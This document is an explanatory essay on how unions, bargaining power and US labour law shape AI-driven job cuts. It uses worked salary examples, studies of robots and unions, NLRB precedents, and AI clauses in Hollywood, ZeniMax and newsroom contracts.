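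AI is also creating jobs, mostly for electricians and steelworkers. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction that data centres need has risen since 2022 by 319,000 more than the general trend in construction would predict. Lichtenberg warns against offsetting this estimate of unusual growth against the number of job cuts, which is a count of announcements. The construction work ends when the buildings are finished, but it helps explain why national employment has held up while some office occupations shrink.

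Goldman expects the present market, with little hiring and few layoffs, to last about another year before AI starts to displace more workers, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimates that up to 9 per cent of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI. He argues that automation does little damage in a healthy economy and much more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

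If Briggs is right, the timing of displacement matters at least as much as the total. Nine per cent of employed Americans is about 14.7 million people. If they were displaced evenly over ten years and each took five months to find work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. If a recession concentrated half of the displacement in two years, the rate would rise by about 0.9 points, and probably more, because finding work takes longer when few employers are hiring.

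## How bargaining power affects automation and who pays for it

Workers who lose their jobs to AI bear most of the cost themselves when employees cannot bargain. If employees can bargain, the firm may have to pay part of that cost, and this can change which jobs it cuts.

Suppose a firm pays a worker $120,000 a year and has no other costs for the job. If the firm dismisses the worker, she spends eight months unemployed and then finds a job at $90,000 a year. Over three years she earns $210,000 instead of $360,000, a loss of $150,000. The table compares this loss with the firm's saving if AI does the work equally well at either of two prices.

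| Over three years | AI costs $40,000 a year | AI costs $90,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Firm saves | $240,000 | $90,000 |
| Worker loses | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Combined result | $90,000 gain | $60,000 loss |

Without bargaining, the firm cuts the job at either AI price, because both save it money, and the worker bears the whole loss. If the firm needs the worker's agreement, it can still replace the worker with the cheaper AI by paying $150,000 in compensation and keeping $90,000, though a strong union might win a larger share. At the higher price, the saving is too small to compensate the worker in full, so the firm may keep the worker. The firm gains less than the worker loses when the AI costs more than $70,000 a year.

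Severance usually covers much less than the worker loses. In February 2026, Block offered 20 weeks' basic pay, which would give this worker about $46,000, less than a third of the loss.

A pay cut could also save the job when AI costs $90,000. Any salary between $70,000 and $90,000 would leave the worker better off than a dismissal and cost the firm less than AI. Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff openly, but the threat of automation can hold wages down. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) found that exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. Counts of job cuts don't include the effect on wages because these workers keep their jobs.

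### How much displaced workers lose

The $30,000 gap between the old and new salaries is realistic, at least by older evidence. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left distressed firms in the 1980s. The workers' long-term losses averaged 25 per cent of earnings a year, or $30,000 on a salary of $120,000. Even those who found jobs at similar firms had substantial losses.

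Those workers were looking for jobs in a weak regional economy, so someone who leaves a profitable software company in 2026 may do better. But if AI now does a worker's old tasks everywhere, that worker could do worse, because other employers will also have stopped hiring people to do those tasks.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) followed German manufacturing workers for 20 years from 1994 and found that robots hardly changed their average earnings. But this average hid significant losses among workers who had to leave their plant or industry. Those who stayed at their plants gained as they moved into new tasks.

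### When the worker's loss is economic rent

Part of the worker's loss in the example is economic rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in the next best job. This rent is $30,000 a year, or $90,000 over three years. When the firm eliminates the job, it stops paying the rent and keeps the money, so society as a whole is no poorer. The remaining $60,000 is a loss to society, because it is the value of work the person would have done during eight months of unemployment, and nobody receives it.

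If the worker had moved straight into the $90,000 job, their only loss would have been $90,000 of rent. With AI costing $90,000 a year, the firm would have saved the same amount. The cut would have transferred money from the worker to the firm without changing total output, so the only dispute would have been over who should get the money.

Some workers earn rent, which is pay above what they could earn elsewhere. When a firm automates their jobs, it keeps that rent, so a union can't count the worker's whole loss as a loss to society, and an executive can't count the firm's whole saving as a productivity gain. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation may disproportionately target high-rent jobs, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) note in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Firms save most by eliminating those jobs, even when AI costs only slightly less than the value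 of what the worker could produce elsewhere.

Some of what looks like rent repays an earlier investment. An employee may spend years learning a firm's systems, a skill no other employer will pay for, expecting higher pay later. If the firm stops paying as soon as AI can do the job, future employees will have less reason to learn such skills. The same problem arises when a firm asks staff to teach an AI system their work and offers them no share of the savings.

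### Investment, wages and new entrants

Critics of bargaining worry that it deters investment. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on a system that works only if its staff cooperate. Once the firm has spent the money, the staff can demand higher pay, and managers who foresee this may not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, tested this argument with a German reform that exempted certain companies incorporated after August 1994 from giving workers a third of their board seats. Comparing companies founded before and after that date separates the effect of the seats from most other differences between firms. In the long term, companies with workers on the board had 40 to 50 per cent more capital, the opposite of what the hold-up argument predicts, and their wages were no higher. In a 2019 draft, Jäger and colleagues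 also found that these companies had more capital per worker and outsourced less, so they were not avoiding machinery to protect jobs.

A third of the seats gives workers information and influence but not a veto, so the study doesn't show what would happen if they could block job cuts. Hold-up should also be less of a problem when a firm rents AI by the month and can cancel, although it can't recover what it spent adapting the system to its business.

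Unions may also speed up automation by raising wages. If a union raises the cost of the job in the example to $130,000, AI that costs $125,000 becomes worth buying. *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change* (2023) used changes in Norway's tax rules for union members to isolate the effect of membership between 2000 and 2014. It found that unions raised the pay of workers in routine jobs relative to other workers, which gives employers more reason to automate those jobs. But a union that negotiates severance makes dismissals more expensive, so theory alone can't show whether unions speed up automation or slow it down.

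The hardest objection for unions to answer is that protecting current staff can harm people the firm would otherwise have hired. Wesselbaum (2018) found in *The effects of unions on job flows* that unions reduce the rates at which people lose and find jobs. According to *Unions and Automation Risk*, automation can lead workplaces to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but unions cancel out this effect.

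### What happened when factories bought robots

The best historical evidence on how unions affect automation comes from studies of robots. Dauth and colleagues compared 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. They estimated each district's exposure to robots from its 1994 mix of industries and the number of robots each industry later installed nationally. To avoid mistaking a boom in a German industry for an effect of robots, they used robot adoption in other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase due to better technology.

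Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Existing employees became more likely to stay at their plants, and three-quarters of this increase came from people who moved into a different occupation there. Young people bore most of the adjustment because factories hired fewer of them. Many went into services instead, and more went to university, so they may not have been worse off in the long run.

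Dauth and colleagues then split the districts by union density in 1993. The table shows, in percentage points, how one more robot per 1,000 workers changed manufacturing employment over the 20 years. The total also includes smaller groups that the table omits.

| Group | Higher union density | Lower union density |
|---|---|---|
| Existing workers still at the same plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Existing workers at other manufacturing plants | −0.26 | −0.29 |
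| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Total manufacturing employment | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Manufacturing lost about a third as many jobs where unions were stronger. Young entrants also lost less there, which is evidence against the view that unions protect members at the expense of newcomers. However, the margins of error are wide, and each difference could be due to chance. Dauth and colleagues also caution that the districts may differ in ways other than union density.

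In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) had better data on individual workplaces. They followed 17,721 production workers at 718 German plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker at a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker at a plant without them, separately for plants with and without works councils.

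Installing robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to still be at their plant three years later if it had a council, but had no such effect at plants without one. Councils helped older workers most, raising their chance of having a job anywhere by 2 percentage points. Older workers and those in routine manual jobs were also paid about 3.5 per cent more than they would have been without a council, mainly because councils prevented pay cuts.

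Plants with councils bought no fewer robots than plants without them, but they bought better ones, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. They already trained a larger share of their workers, and this gap widened from about 5 percentage points to 15 while they were installing the robots. This fits the worked example if councils make dismissals more costly, because firms would still adopt technology that saves a lot of money but give up on technology that is barely profitable.

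However, works councils are more common at large, productive plants, and better management could explain why those plants kept more of their staff, even compared with plants of similar size. The councils made a difference only where employers could easily replace workers. Where labour was scarce, plants without councils kept just as many of their staff. Representation should therefore matter most to people who are easy to replace, as many junior office workers were in the weak hiring market of 2026.

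Unions may add little where the law already protects everyone from dismissal. In the Netherlands, which has such a law, ten Berge, Lippényi and colleagues found that union density in an industry did not change how new technology affected the risk of losing a job.

Comparisons between countries are less favourable to unions. *Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) covers 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. As robot use grew in strongly unionised countries, industry employed a smaller share of young and less educated workers and a larger share of graduates. Young and less educated workers did better in weakly unionised countries.

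But strongly unionised countries started with about 21 per cent of their less educated workers in industry, compared with about 16 per cent in weakly unionised countries, and both groups moved towards 18 or 19 per cent. Unemployment among less educated workers fell in weakly unionised countries as robots spread, but only to about the level that strongly unionised countries already had. Many of the weakly unionised countries are in Central and Eastern Europe, where foreign manufacturers were opening new factories in these years. That could explain why industrial jobs and robots increased together there, regardless of what unions did.

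### Why job protection may not help people looking for work

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses a simulation to separate jobs lost through dismissal from jobs lost through reduced hiring. In the simulation, 25 firms can fill each position with either an AI system or one of 300 people. A firm dismisses someone if the wages it would save over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing them. When AI costs 70 per cent of a human wage, the firm saves 3.6 periods' pay, so a firing cost of two periods' pay doesn't prevent dismissals but a cost of eight does.

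At the lower firing cost, AI reduced employment by an average of 12.2 people. At the higher firing cost, nobody was dismissed, but employment still fell by 5.0 because AI filled some vacancies that would otherwise have gone to people. Protection from dismissal therefore prevented about 60 per cent of the job losses.

These figures illustrate the mechanism but can't be used as a forecast. Wages in the simulation never change, and firms ignore firing costs when they decide whether to create a position. Real employers may hire fewer people if dismissing them is expensive, so the simulation could make job protection look better than it is. Oddly, AI in the simulation displaces more people when it costs as much as they do than when it is cheaper, because cheap AI leads firms to expand. That result depends on AI systems applying for jobs and reaching vacancies before people do, which is hard to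 believe if the AI saves the employer no money.

In the American payroll data, the decline among workers aged 22 to 25 comes largely from reduced hiring. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), employers in those data adjusted mainly through employment rather than wages. A union that negotiated only severance and pay would therefore do nothing for most of the people affected. To help them, it would have to bargain over recruitment, for example by securing a minimum number of trainee places.

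### What may not carry over to AI

The German evidence concerns production workers in factories with well-established unions and works councils. Most office workers in the United States have neither. Robots also spread slowly, which left time to retrain some workers and let others retire. The average German district gained fewer than five robots per 1,000 workers in 20 years, whereas a firm can give every employee an AI subscription within weeks.

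Whether displaced workers can find other work may matter even more. Young Germans who missed out on factory jobs moved into services and higher education, and the largest job growth was in business services such as information technology. Language models can do much of the work in those services. If AI reduces hiring in several office occupations at once, workers will find it harder to move between them, and bargaining at one firm won't create jobs elsewhere.

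Office work is also easier to send abroad or to a contractor than assembly-line work. An employer facing a costly agreement could weaken the union by threatening to move the work, or avoid some of the agreement's terms by moving the work before automating it.

Researchers have barely begun to measure how unions change AI's effects on jobs. A 2025 survey by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for working conditions, found that 20 per cent of service-sector unions reported a collective agreement that addressed AI, while 42 per cent were in related talks or negotiations. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites these figures as evidence that unions recognise the risks. The figures show how common such agreements are, but not whether members were more likely to keep their jobs. *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the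 European labour markets* (2026) covers 24.5 million workers in 15 countries, but it studies robots rather than AI, and its data end in 2018.

### "The AI Layoff Trap"

Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University argue that job cuts also harm other firms, because people who lose their jobs buy less. Each firm bears only part of the demand lost through its own cuts, so firms together cut more jobs than is good even for their own profits.

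Suppose ten firms make up an industry, and their workers spend half their income on its products. A worker who loses a $120,000 job replaces 30 per cent of that income through a new job or benefits. Both shares are illustrative values from the paper. The worker's income falls by $84,000 a year, so the ten firms together lose $42,000 in annual sales. The firm that made the cut loses a tenth of that, or $4,200.

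If AI costs $90,000 a year and only one of the ten firms replaces workers with it, that firm saves $30,000 and loses $4,200 in sales, so it comes out $25,800 ahead. The other nine lose $37,800 between them. If all ten firms make the same cut, each saves $30,000 but loses $42,000 in sales, leaving it $12,000 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that held back would give up the $30,000 saving and still lose sales from the others' cuts.

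In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each job cut reduces the industry's sales by *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and *η* is the share of lost income that they replace. Each of the *N* firms loses only *ℓ*/*N*, so it compares its saving with that amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that each further job is harder to automate than the last, with the difficulty rising at a rate *k*. As long as firms would automate some jobs but not all, the excess share of jobs they automate is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. The excess is zero for a monopoly, which bears the whole loss, and rises with the number of firms.

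Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think private bargaining can't solve this problem. Suppose a union wins severance worth $20,000 a year for each job cut. The firm's saving falls from $30,000 to $10,000. The worker spends half the severance on the industry's products, which reduces the industry's lost sales from $42,000 to $32,000. The firm loses a tenth of that, $3,200, so it still gains $6,800 and makes the cut. The other firms bear most of the lost sales but aren't part of the negotiation.

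Firms could instead agree to limit cuts, but each would profit by breaking the agreement, and its rivals can't easily see how much of its work it has automated. If only six of the ten joined, the six would still ignore the harm their cuts do to the other four. The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the harm to other firms, which is $37,800 a year in this example. A tax on profits would not work, because the choice that earns a firm the most before tax also earns it the most after tax.

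The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers replace. The worker in the first example earned $210,000 over three years instead of $360,000, or 58 per cent of the original income. At that rate, rather than 30 per cent, lost sales would be only $25,000 a year, less than the firm's $30,000 saving, so all ten firms would gain if they all made the cut. Firms would still cut too many jobs where the saving was smaller. If displaced workers replaced all their income, the problem would disappear, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge.

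The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products, and that the $90,000 paid for AI creates no demand for those products. In reality, AI companies pay staff, builders and electricity suppliers, who spend some of that money. The paper also covers the case where owners spend part of their profits, which makes the problem smaller but usually does not remove it. It does not cover the effect of a central bank cutting interest rates when spending falls.

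A more fundamental weakness is that the paper measures the loss by adding up wages and profits in money, which leaves out the benefit to customers from lower prices. In the basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before, and prices fall until customers buy all of it, so anyone whose income has not fallen can buy more. The paper's conclusion that automation makes both workers and owners worse off is therefore less certain than it sounds.

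Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the clearest evidence of the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but that too few workers have been displaced so far to test this. The evidence from late 2026 shows no sign of the trap. American unemployment was low, and Block, whose layoffs they cite, had just raised its profit forecast. Their model is more useful as a warning about much larger and faster job losses than as an explanation of the cuts so far.

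Even if the trap is real, the case against bargaining applies only to deals between a single firm and its workers, and to voluntary agreements among firms. A union that negotiated with all ten firms at once could win a contract that courts would enforce. If the contract required each firm to pay severance of about $37,800 a year for every job it automated, it would discourage roughly as many cuts as the tax, and the money would go to the workers who lost those jobs. Firms outside the agreement could still undercut those inside it, so it would have to cover nearly the whole industry. Such agreements are common in parts of Europe but rare in the United States, where unions usually bargain with one employer at a time.

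## What American unions can bargain over and what their contracts say about AI

An American company may be free to replace union members with AI without bargaining over the decision, as long as it bargains over severance and other consequences. Unions can win stronger rights in a contract, and many have tried since 2023. Most of the clauses they have won regulate how the employer uses AI, and only a few prevent job cuts.

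### Which decisions an employer must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires private employers to bargain in good faith with their employees' union over pay, hours and other conditions of work. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), whose members the president appoints, enforces it. State laws govern most bargaining with public employers.

The duty to bargain requires the employer to give the union notice, share relevant information and consider its proposals, but neither side has to agree to anything. A union with the right to bargain over a job cut can therefore propose alternatives, but if the talks reach an impasse, where more discussion would achieve nothing, the employer can usually make the cut anyway.

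Whether a union gets the chance to bargain over job cuts depends largely on three rulings. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor that did the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first, because its basic operation had not changed and it wanted to lower its labour costs, which a union can help to do by accepting, say, fewer people on each shift.

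In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company gave up a contract with a nursing home in a dispute over the fee the home paid, and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company could close part of its business without bargaining over the decision. It reasoned that employers must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The union had little to offer in this case because it had no control over the fee.

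In *Dubuque Packing* (1991), a case about a meatpacker that had moved its hog slaughtering from Iowa to Illinois, the NLRB ruled that an employer must bargain over moving union members' work unless the move involves a basic change in the business. Even without such a change, the employer need not bargain if it can show that labour costs played no part in the decision, or that the union could not have offered savings large enough to change it.

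### Whether an AI layoff resembles subcontracting

As of early 2026, the NLRB had not ruled on whether employers must bargain before replacing people with AI. Kyriakoudes (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Creative Professions Is the New Subcontracting* that they must, because replacing union members with AI is much like contracting out their work, as in *Fibreboard*. The comparison is strongest when the company sells the same product as before and AI does the same work for less.

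Past cases about automation give the argument some support. The NLRB twice held that an employer had to bargain before replacing printing workers with automated equipment, though both rulings came before *First National Maintenance*. In a later case, a cinema chain said it had eliminated its projectionists because of new technology. It had installed that technology years earlier, so a federal appeals court concluded that the chain simply wanted to cut labour costs and should have bargained.

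Employers can answer that AI is a machine, not a contractor. In a separate opinion in *Fibreboard*, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that investing in "labor-saving machinery" was a decision for management alone. His opinion did not bind later courts. The Supreme Court drew on it in *First National Maintenance* but expressly left automation undecided. Employers can also argue that AI changes the business, for instance by letting it sell something no human team could produce.

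The outcome probably depends on why the company is cutting jobs. The table applies the precedents to the five cases that an AI-attributed cut can cover. It also uses *Lapeer Foundry* (1988), in which the NLRB held that employers must bargain over layoffs for economic reasons. The table's answers are predictions by analogy, and the board could reject them.

| Kind of cut | Closest precedent | Must the employer bargain over the decision? |
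|---|---|---|
| Realised substitution | *Fibreboard* | Probably, if AI does the same work more cheaply |
| Anticipatory cut | *Fibreboard* | Probably, since the company still needs the work |
| Financing cut | *Lapeer Foundry* | Probably, unless the company closes one line of business to fund another |
| AI-driven demand loss | *First National Maintenance* or *Lapeer Foundry* | Probably not if it closes the line, probably yes if it only reduces staff |
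| AI washing | Whichever fits the real reason | Depends on the real reason |

If the NLRB applied the *Dubuque* test to AI, whether an employer has to bargain could depend on the price of the AI. In the earlier example of a worker on $120,000, a pay cut could make the worker cheaper than AI that costs $90,000 a year, so the two sides would have something to bargain over. If the AI costs $40,000, the worker would not accept a pay cut large enough to match it, and the employer could argue that bargaining would be pointless. The duty to bargain would then be weakest where AI is cheapest and the most jobs are at risk.

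An executive's public statements could become evidence in such a case. If Block's engineers had belonged to a union, they could have cited Jack Dorsey's claim that a smaller team could do more to argue that the company wanted the same work from fewer people. Block could have cited his plan to rebuild the company around AI to argue that it was changing direction. A chief executive of a unionised company who credits AI for job cuts to impress investors therefore risks giving the union evidence that the cuts were about labour costs.

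### Effects bargaining and the labour board in 2026

Even when an employer can decide on a job cut alone, it must bargain over the effects, such as severance, the order of layoffs, health insurance and rights to return. Under *First National Maintenance*, these talks must happen at a "meaningful time", so the employer can't wait until everyone has left. But a union has little leverage once the company has made its decision. The penalty for skipping the talks is also light, since the NLRB's standard order can require as little as two weeks' pay for each affected worker.

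A contract can reduce a union's rights as well as add to them. Employers often ask for a management-rights clause, which lists decisions they may make without bargaining. The two sides then argue over how precisely the clause has to describe a decision. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), a rubbish-collection company put video cameras in its 400 trucks without consulting the union. Morgan Lewis (2024) reports that the company relied on its contractual right to "implement changes in equipment".

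The NLRB ruled that those words were too general. Its announcement, *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*, explains that a union gives up its right to bargain only if it does so clearly and unmistakably. From 2019 until that ruling, the board used a looser test under which, according to the National Law Review, an employer could act alone if the change was "within the compass or scope" of the contract's wording.

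If a contract lets a publisher "change production methods" but does not mention AI, the publisher could probably bring in an AI copy editor without bargaining under the looser test. It probably couldn't under the stricter test, because the union never clearly agreed to give up its say over AI.

The looser test may soon return. On 26 August 2026 the NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, who decides which cases the agency prosecutes, listed precedents that she wants the board to overturn. The list includes management-rights waivers, according to CDF Labor Law's *GC Carey Issues Much-Anticipated NLRB Guidance* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) notes that the board has historically reversed a precedent only with three votes. The appointment of James Macy on 17 August made a reversal possible. Jackson Lewis says the new board has a 3–1 Republican majority, but that existing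 precedent controls until the board changes it.

Carey also favours sending complaints to the dispute procedures in the parties' contracts, according to Vedder Price. Some unions have withdrawn untested cases for fear that the board would set a precedent against them. A union that wants a say over AI is therefore safer with an explicit contract clause than relying on an argument about *Fibreboard*.

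### Contract terms from notice to a ban

Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (April 2026) reported that unions were prioritizing language that would prevent mass layoffs related to AI. Contracts more often contain weaker terms. The table ranks the main kinds of terms roughly by how far they restrict the employer.

| Term | What the employer has to do | Can it still replace people with AI? |
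|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union before AI affects members' work | Yes |
| Consultation | Hear workers' views before deciding | Yes |
| Retraining | Teach staff to use AI or do another job | Yes |
| Severance | Pay people who lose their jobs | Yes, at a price |
| Limits on use | Keep AI out of some tasks, or have a person check its work | For some tasks |
| Consent | Get permission from the person whose work or likeness AI will use | Only if that person agrees |
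| Ban on AI layoffs | Keep people whose work AI could do | No, but it can cut jobs for other reasons |

The ranking is only a guide, because a generous severance clause may save more jobs than a vague limit on use. Consultation clauses also vary in strength. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that Kaiser, a health care provider, agreed with an alliance of unions to include workers' views in its decisions about AI. How much that restrains Kaiser depends on how early it asks for those views and whether it has to explain rejecting them.

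Retraining clauses are often modest. The *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025) lets game testers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, spend up to four paid hours a month on learning if their supervisor approves. That is about 2 per cent of their working time, which may be enough to learn a new tool but probably not a new occupation.

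The same contract sets severance at one week's pay for every six months of service, from a minimum of four weeks to a maximum of 39. ZeniMax must also give 60 days' notice on full pay. A tester with five years' service would therefore get about eight and a half weeks' paid notice and ten weeks' severance, less than 19 weeks' pay in all. Block, which set its terms without a union, offered 25 weeks' pay to an American employee with the same service in February 2026. The testers' terms are more secure, because Microsoft cannot reduce them before May 2028 unless the union agrees, whereas Block changed its own between February and November.

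The Culinary Union's contracts in Las Vegas provide extra severance for people who lose their jobs to technology. They also require employers to bargain over the decision to introduce AI, so the union's members don't need to persuade the NLRB that AI is like a contractor.

Some union contracts contain outright bans. AFT (2026), the teachers' union, publicises a clause at Eastern Illinois University, a public employer, that prohibits layoffs directly resulting from generative AI. An October 2026 contract covering seven people at Solid State Books in Washington allows AI to enhance employees' work but not to replace or displace them (Labor Heritage Foundation, *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*). The International Longshoremen's Association won a ban on fully automated technology for a much larger group, but dockworkers can close ports by striking,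 and few office workers have similar power.

An employer bound by a ban on AI layoffs can still cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, or by laying people off to pay for data centres and saying, correctly, that AI had not taken over their work. The union would have to prove what caused the cut, and employers hold most of the evidence. The ban also gives the employer good reason not to attribute layoffs to AI, even when AI caused them.

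### The Hollywood agreements of 2023 and 2026

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) ended a 148-day strike in 2023 with an agreement that limits how studios can use AI. According to the union, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Agrees to Union Contract Terms Governing Its Use of AI* (2023), studios can't force writers to use software like ChatGPT or use AI-generated material to dilute their credit. Credit affects what writers earn, so the credit rule removes one financial reason to have AI draft a script and pay a writer less to fix it, though studios can still commission fewer scripts.

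The 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps these rules and adds one about training AI. According to the WGA's summary, companies must tell the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the companies don't have to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary "fairly light" on AI. Members nevertheless approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Screen Daily.

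The summary also mentions an "industry contraction, which has reduced the number of jobs" and strained the union's health fund. AI may have had little to do with that contraction, but it shows that writers can lose work while the AI rules are in force. The clause that protects jobs most directly doesn't mention AI. It requires studios to employ two writers, besides the showrunner, while filming certain series, and the 2026 agreement extends it to more series. Because the rule sets a minimum, the union doesn't have to prove why a studio wanted fewer writers.

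SAG-AFTRA, the union for film and television performers, bargains over two uses of AI: digital replicas, which are computer copies of real performers, and "synthetics", which look human but don't copy any identifiable person. Its 2023 terms require producers to get a performer's consent for a digital replica and to pay the performer for it. Producers also need consent if they prompt an AI system with a performer's name and features to create a character with a recognisable part of that performer's face.

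The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes what the performers added in the four-year deal that began in July 2026. Producers will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language, for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027. They must also pay at least the daily rate to use a replica they did not make.

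Another new clause bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if that use would require consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without it, studios might keep filming with replicas of strikers, and the union would lose much of the leverage it needs to defend the rest of the contract.

The rules on synthetics come closer to protecting jobs. Producers must notify the union and bargain before they use one. They also agree that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value". They must show that it adds this value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. A replica requires consent and payment, so the comparison encourages producers to choose a form of AI from which a performer still earns money.

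If a producer breaks these rules, the union can seek damages above what a human would have earned in the role. If damages were limited to those earnings, a producer caught using a synthetic performer would pay no more than it would have paid an actor, and so would have little reason to obey the rules.

SAG-AFTRA had been expected to go further and ask for a "Tilly tax," named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid the union a human performer's full wage for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long resisted writing rules for technology that has no established use yet.

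Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, argues that the agreed procedure will discourage synthetics anyway. He expects each dispute to take about a month, which is a problem for a producer who has booked a studio, and says that uncertainty over an arbitrator's ruling is "itself a deterrent". But the contract does not define significant additional value, so the union can't be sure how an arbitrator would rule either. A single ruling that accepted a weak justification could make synthetics much easier to use.

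Members ratified the agreement in June. The studios' negotiating body praised the union's "genuine commitment to partnership" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The praise may mean that both sides found the terms workable, or that the studios did not expect them to cost much.

### ZeniMax

Microsoft and the CWA agreed on an AI clause for ZeniMax's game testers in December 2023, during Microsoft's first collective bargaining in the United States. The clause became part of the contract that took effect in June 2025. It commits the company to AI systems that are fair, safe and accountable, but those principles are too general to protect anyone's job. The enforceable part requires the company to "provide notice to the Union and, upon request, bargain the impacts" when AI or other automation may affect testers' work.

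The contract's management-rights clause limits what the union can do with this right. It lets ZeniMax lay people off, abolish positions and choose the methods of doing the work. Unless another clause provides otherwise, "there shall be no duty to bargain over the decision" to use these powers. This wording is much more explicit than the wording about equipment in *Endurance*, so the testers have probably given up any right under *Fibreboard* to bargain over whether AI replaces them. They also can't strike before the contract ends.

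Under its contract, ZeniMax may hire contractors to do testers' work, but this "will not directly result in the reduction of bargaining unit positions". The contract has no such limit on AI. During the negotiations, CWA complained that Microsoft was replacing in-house testing with outsourced labour without telling the union, so outsourcing was the more immediate danger.

ZeniMax laid off 105 testers in 2025, soon after the contract took effect, and 124 in 2026, according to CWA District 2-13's *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* (2026). The contract's AI clause was written for only a few hundred people. The update does not attribute the layoffs to AI, so they don't show that the clause failed, but they do show that it does little when a company gives another reason for layoffs or gives none.

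The union could bargain only over the effects of the layoffs. In July 2026 its members told managers how the layoffs had affected them and asked for information, but ZeniMax's lead negotiator insisted that the contract did not require the company to provide any. The union correctly replied that this duty exists separately from the contract. Federal law requires employers to share information that a union needs for bargaining. The union also objected that ZeniMax had not offered voluntary redundancy first, but this objection is weaker because the contract says only that the company "may elect" to do so.

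The testers did gain money and some security. One temporary worker told Aftermath that everyone would receive guaranteed and "pretty generous" severance. Another said that before the union, temporary staff kept logging in until one day they couldn't.

Colleagues at ZeniMax Online Studios had a union but no contract yet when Microsoft cancelled their game in 2025. Windows Central reported that they kept their jobs while the union and the company negotiated severance. According to Aftermath, this gave them two more months of pay. In this respect they did better than they might have under the testers' contract, which fixes the notice period in advance. However, they had no guarantee of severance and had to negotiate it after the company had decided to cut their jobs.

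After further layoffs at Microsoft's game studios in July 2026, CWA demanded talks over severance, outsourcing contracts, transfers to open jobs and rights to return. Later that month, negotiators for several other ZeniMax groups reported in CWA District 2-13's *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* (2026) that they were trying to get people reinstated and that the company wanted only a short-term arrangement. They also asked members to watch for contractors advertising jobs that sounded like their own. A union may need such evidence to enforce a limit on outsourcing, because it often does not know where the employer has sent the work.

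### The New York Times and Politico

The New York Times Tech Guild, which represents about 600 software engineers, data analysts and other technology staff, reached its first contract in December 2024 after a week-long strike. The union won a "just cause" clause, which requires the company to have a good reason, such as misconduct, to dismiss someone. Such clauses don't normally stop an employer from eliminating a job it no longer needs, including one now done by AI.

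The 2024 contract for journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News requires 60 days' notice and a chance to bargain before the company introduces AI tools that could affect their duties. A person must also oversee the AI's work, which has to meet the newsroom's ethical standards.

The dispute began in August 2024, when the journalists' union, the PEN Guild, filed its first grievance, a formal complaint that an employer has broken the contract. Politico had used AI to publish live summaries of events such as the Democratic National Convention. According to the union, the arbitrator found that these summaries ran prominently on the homepage without human editing (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). The union also objected to Report-Builder, a tool that let paying subscribers generate policy reports under Politico's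 name.

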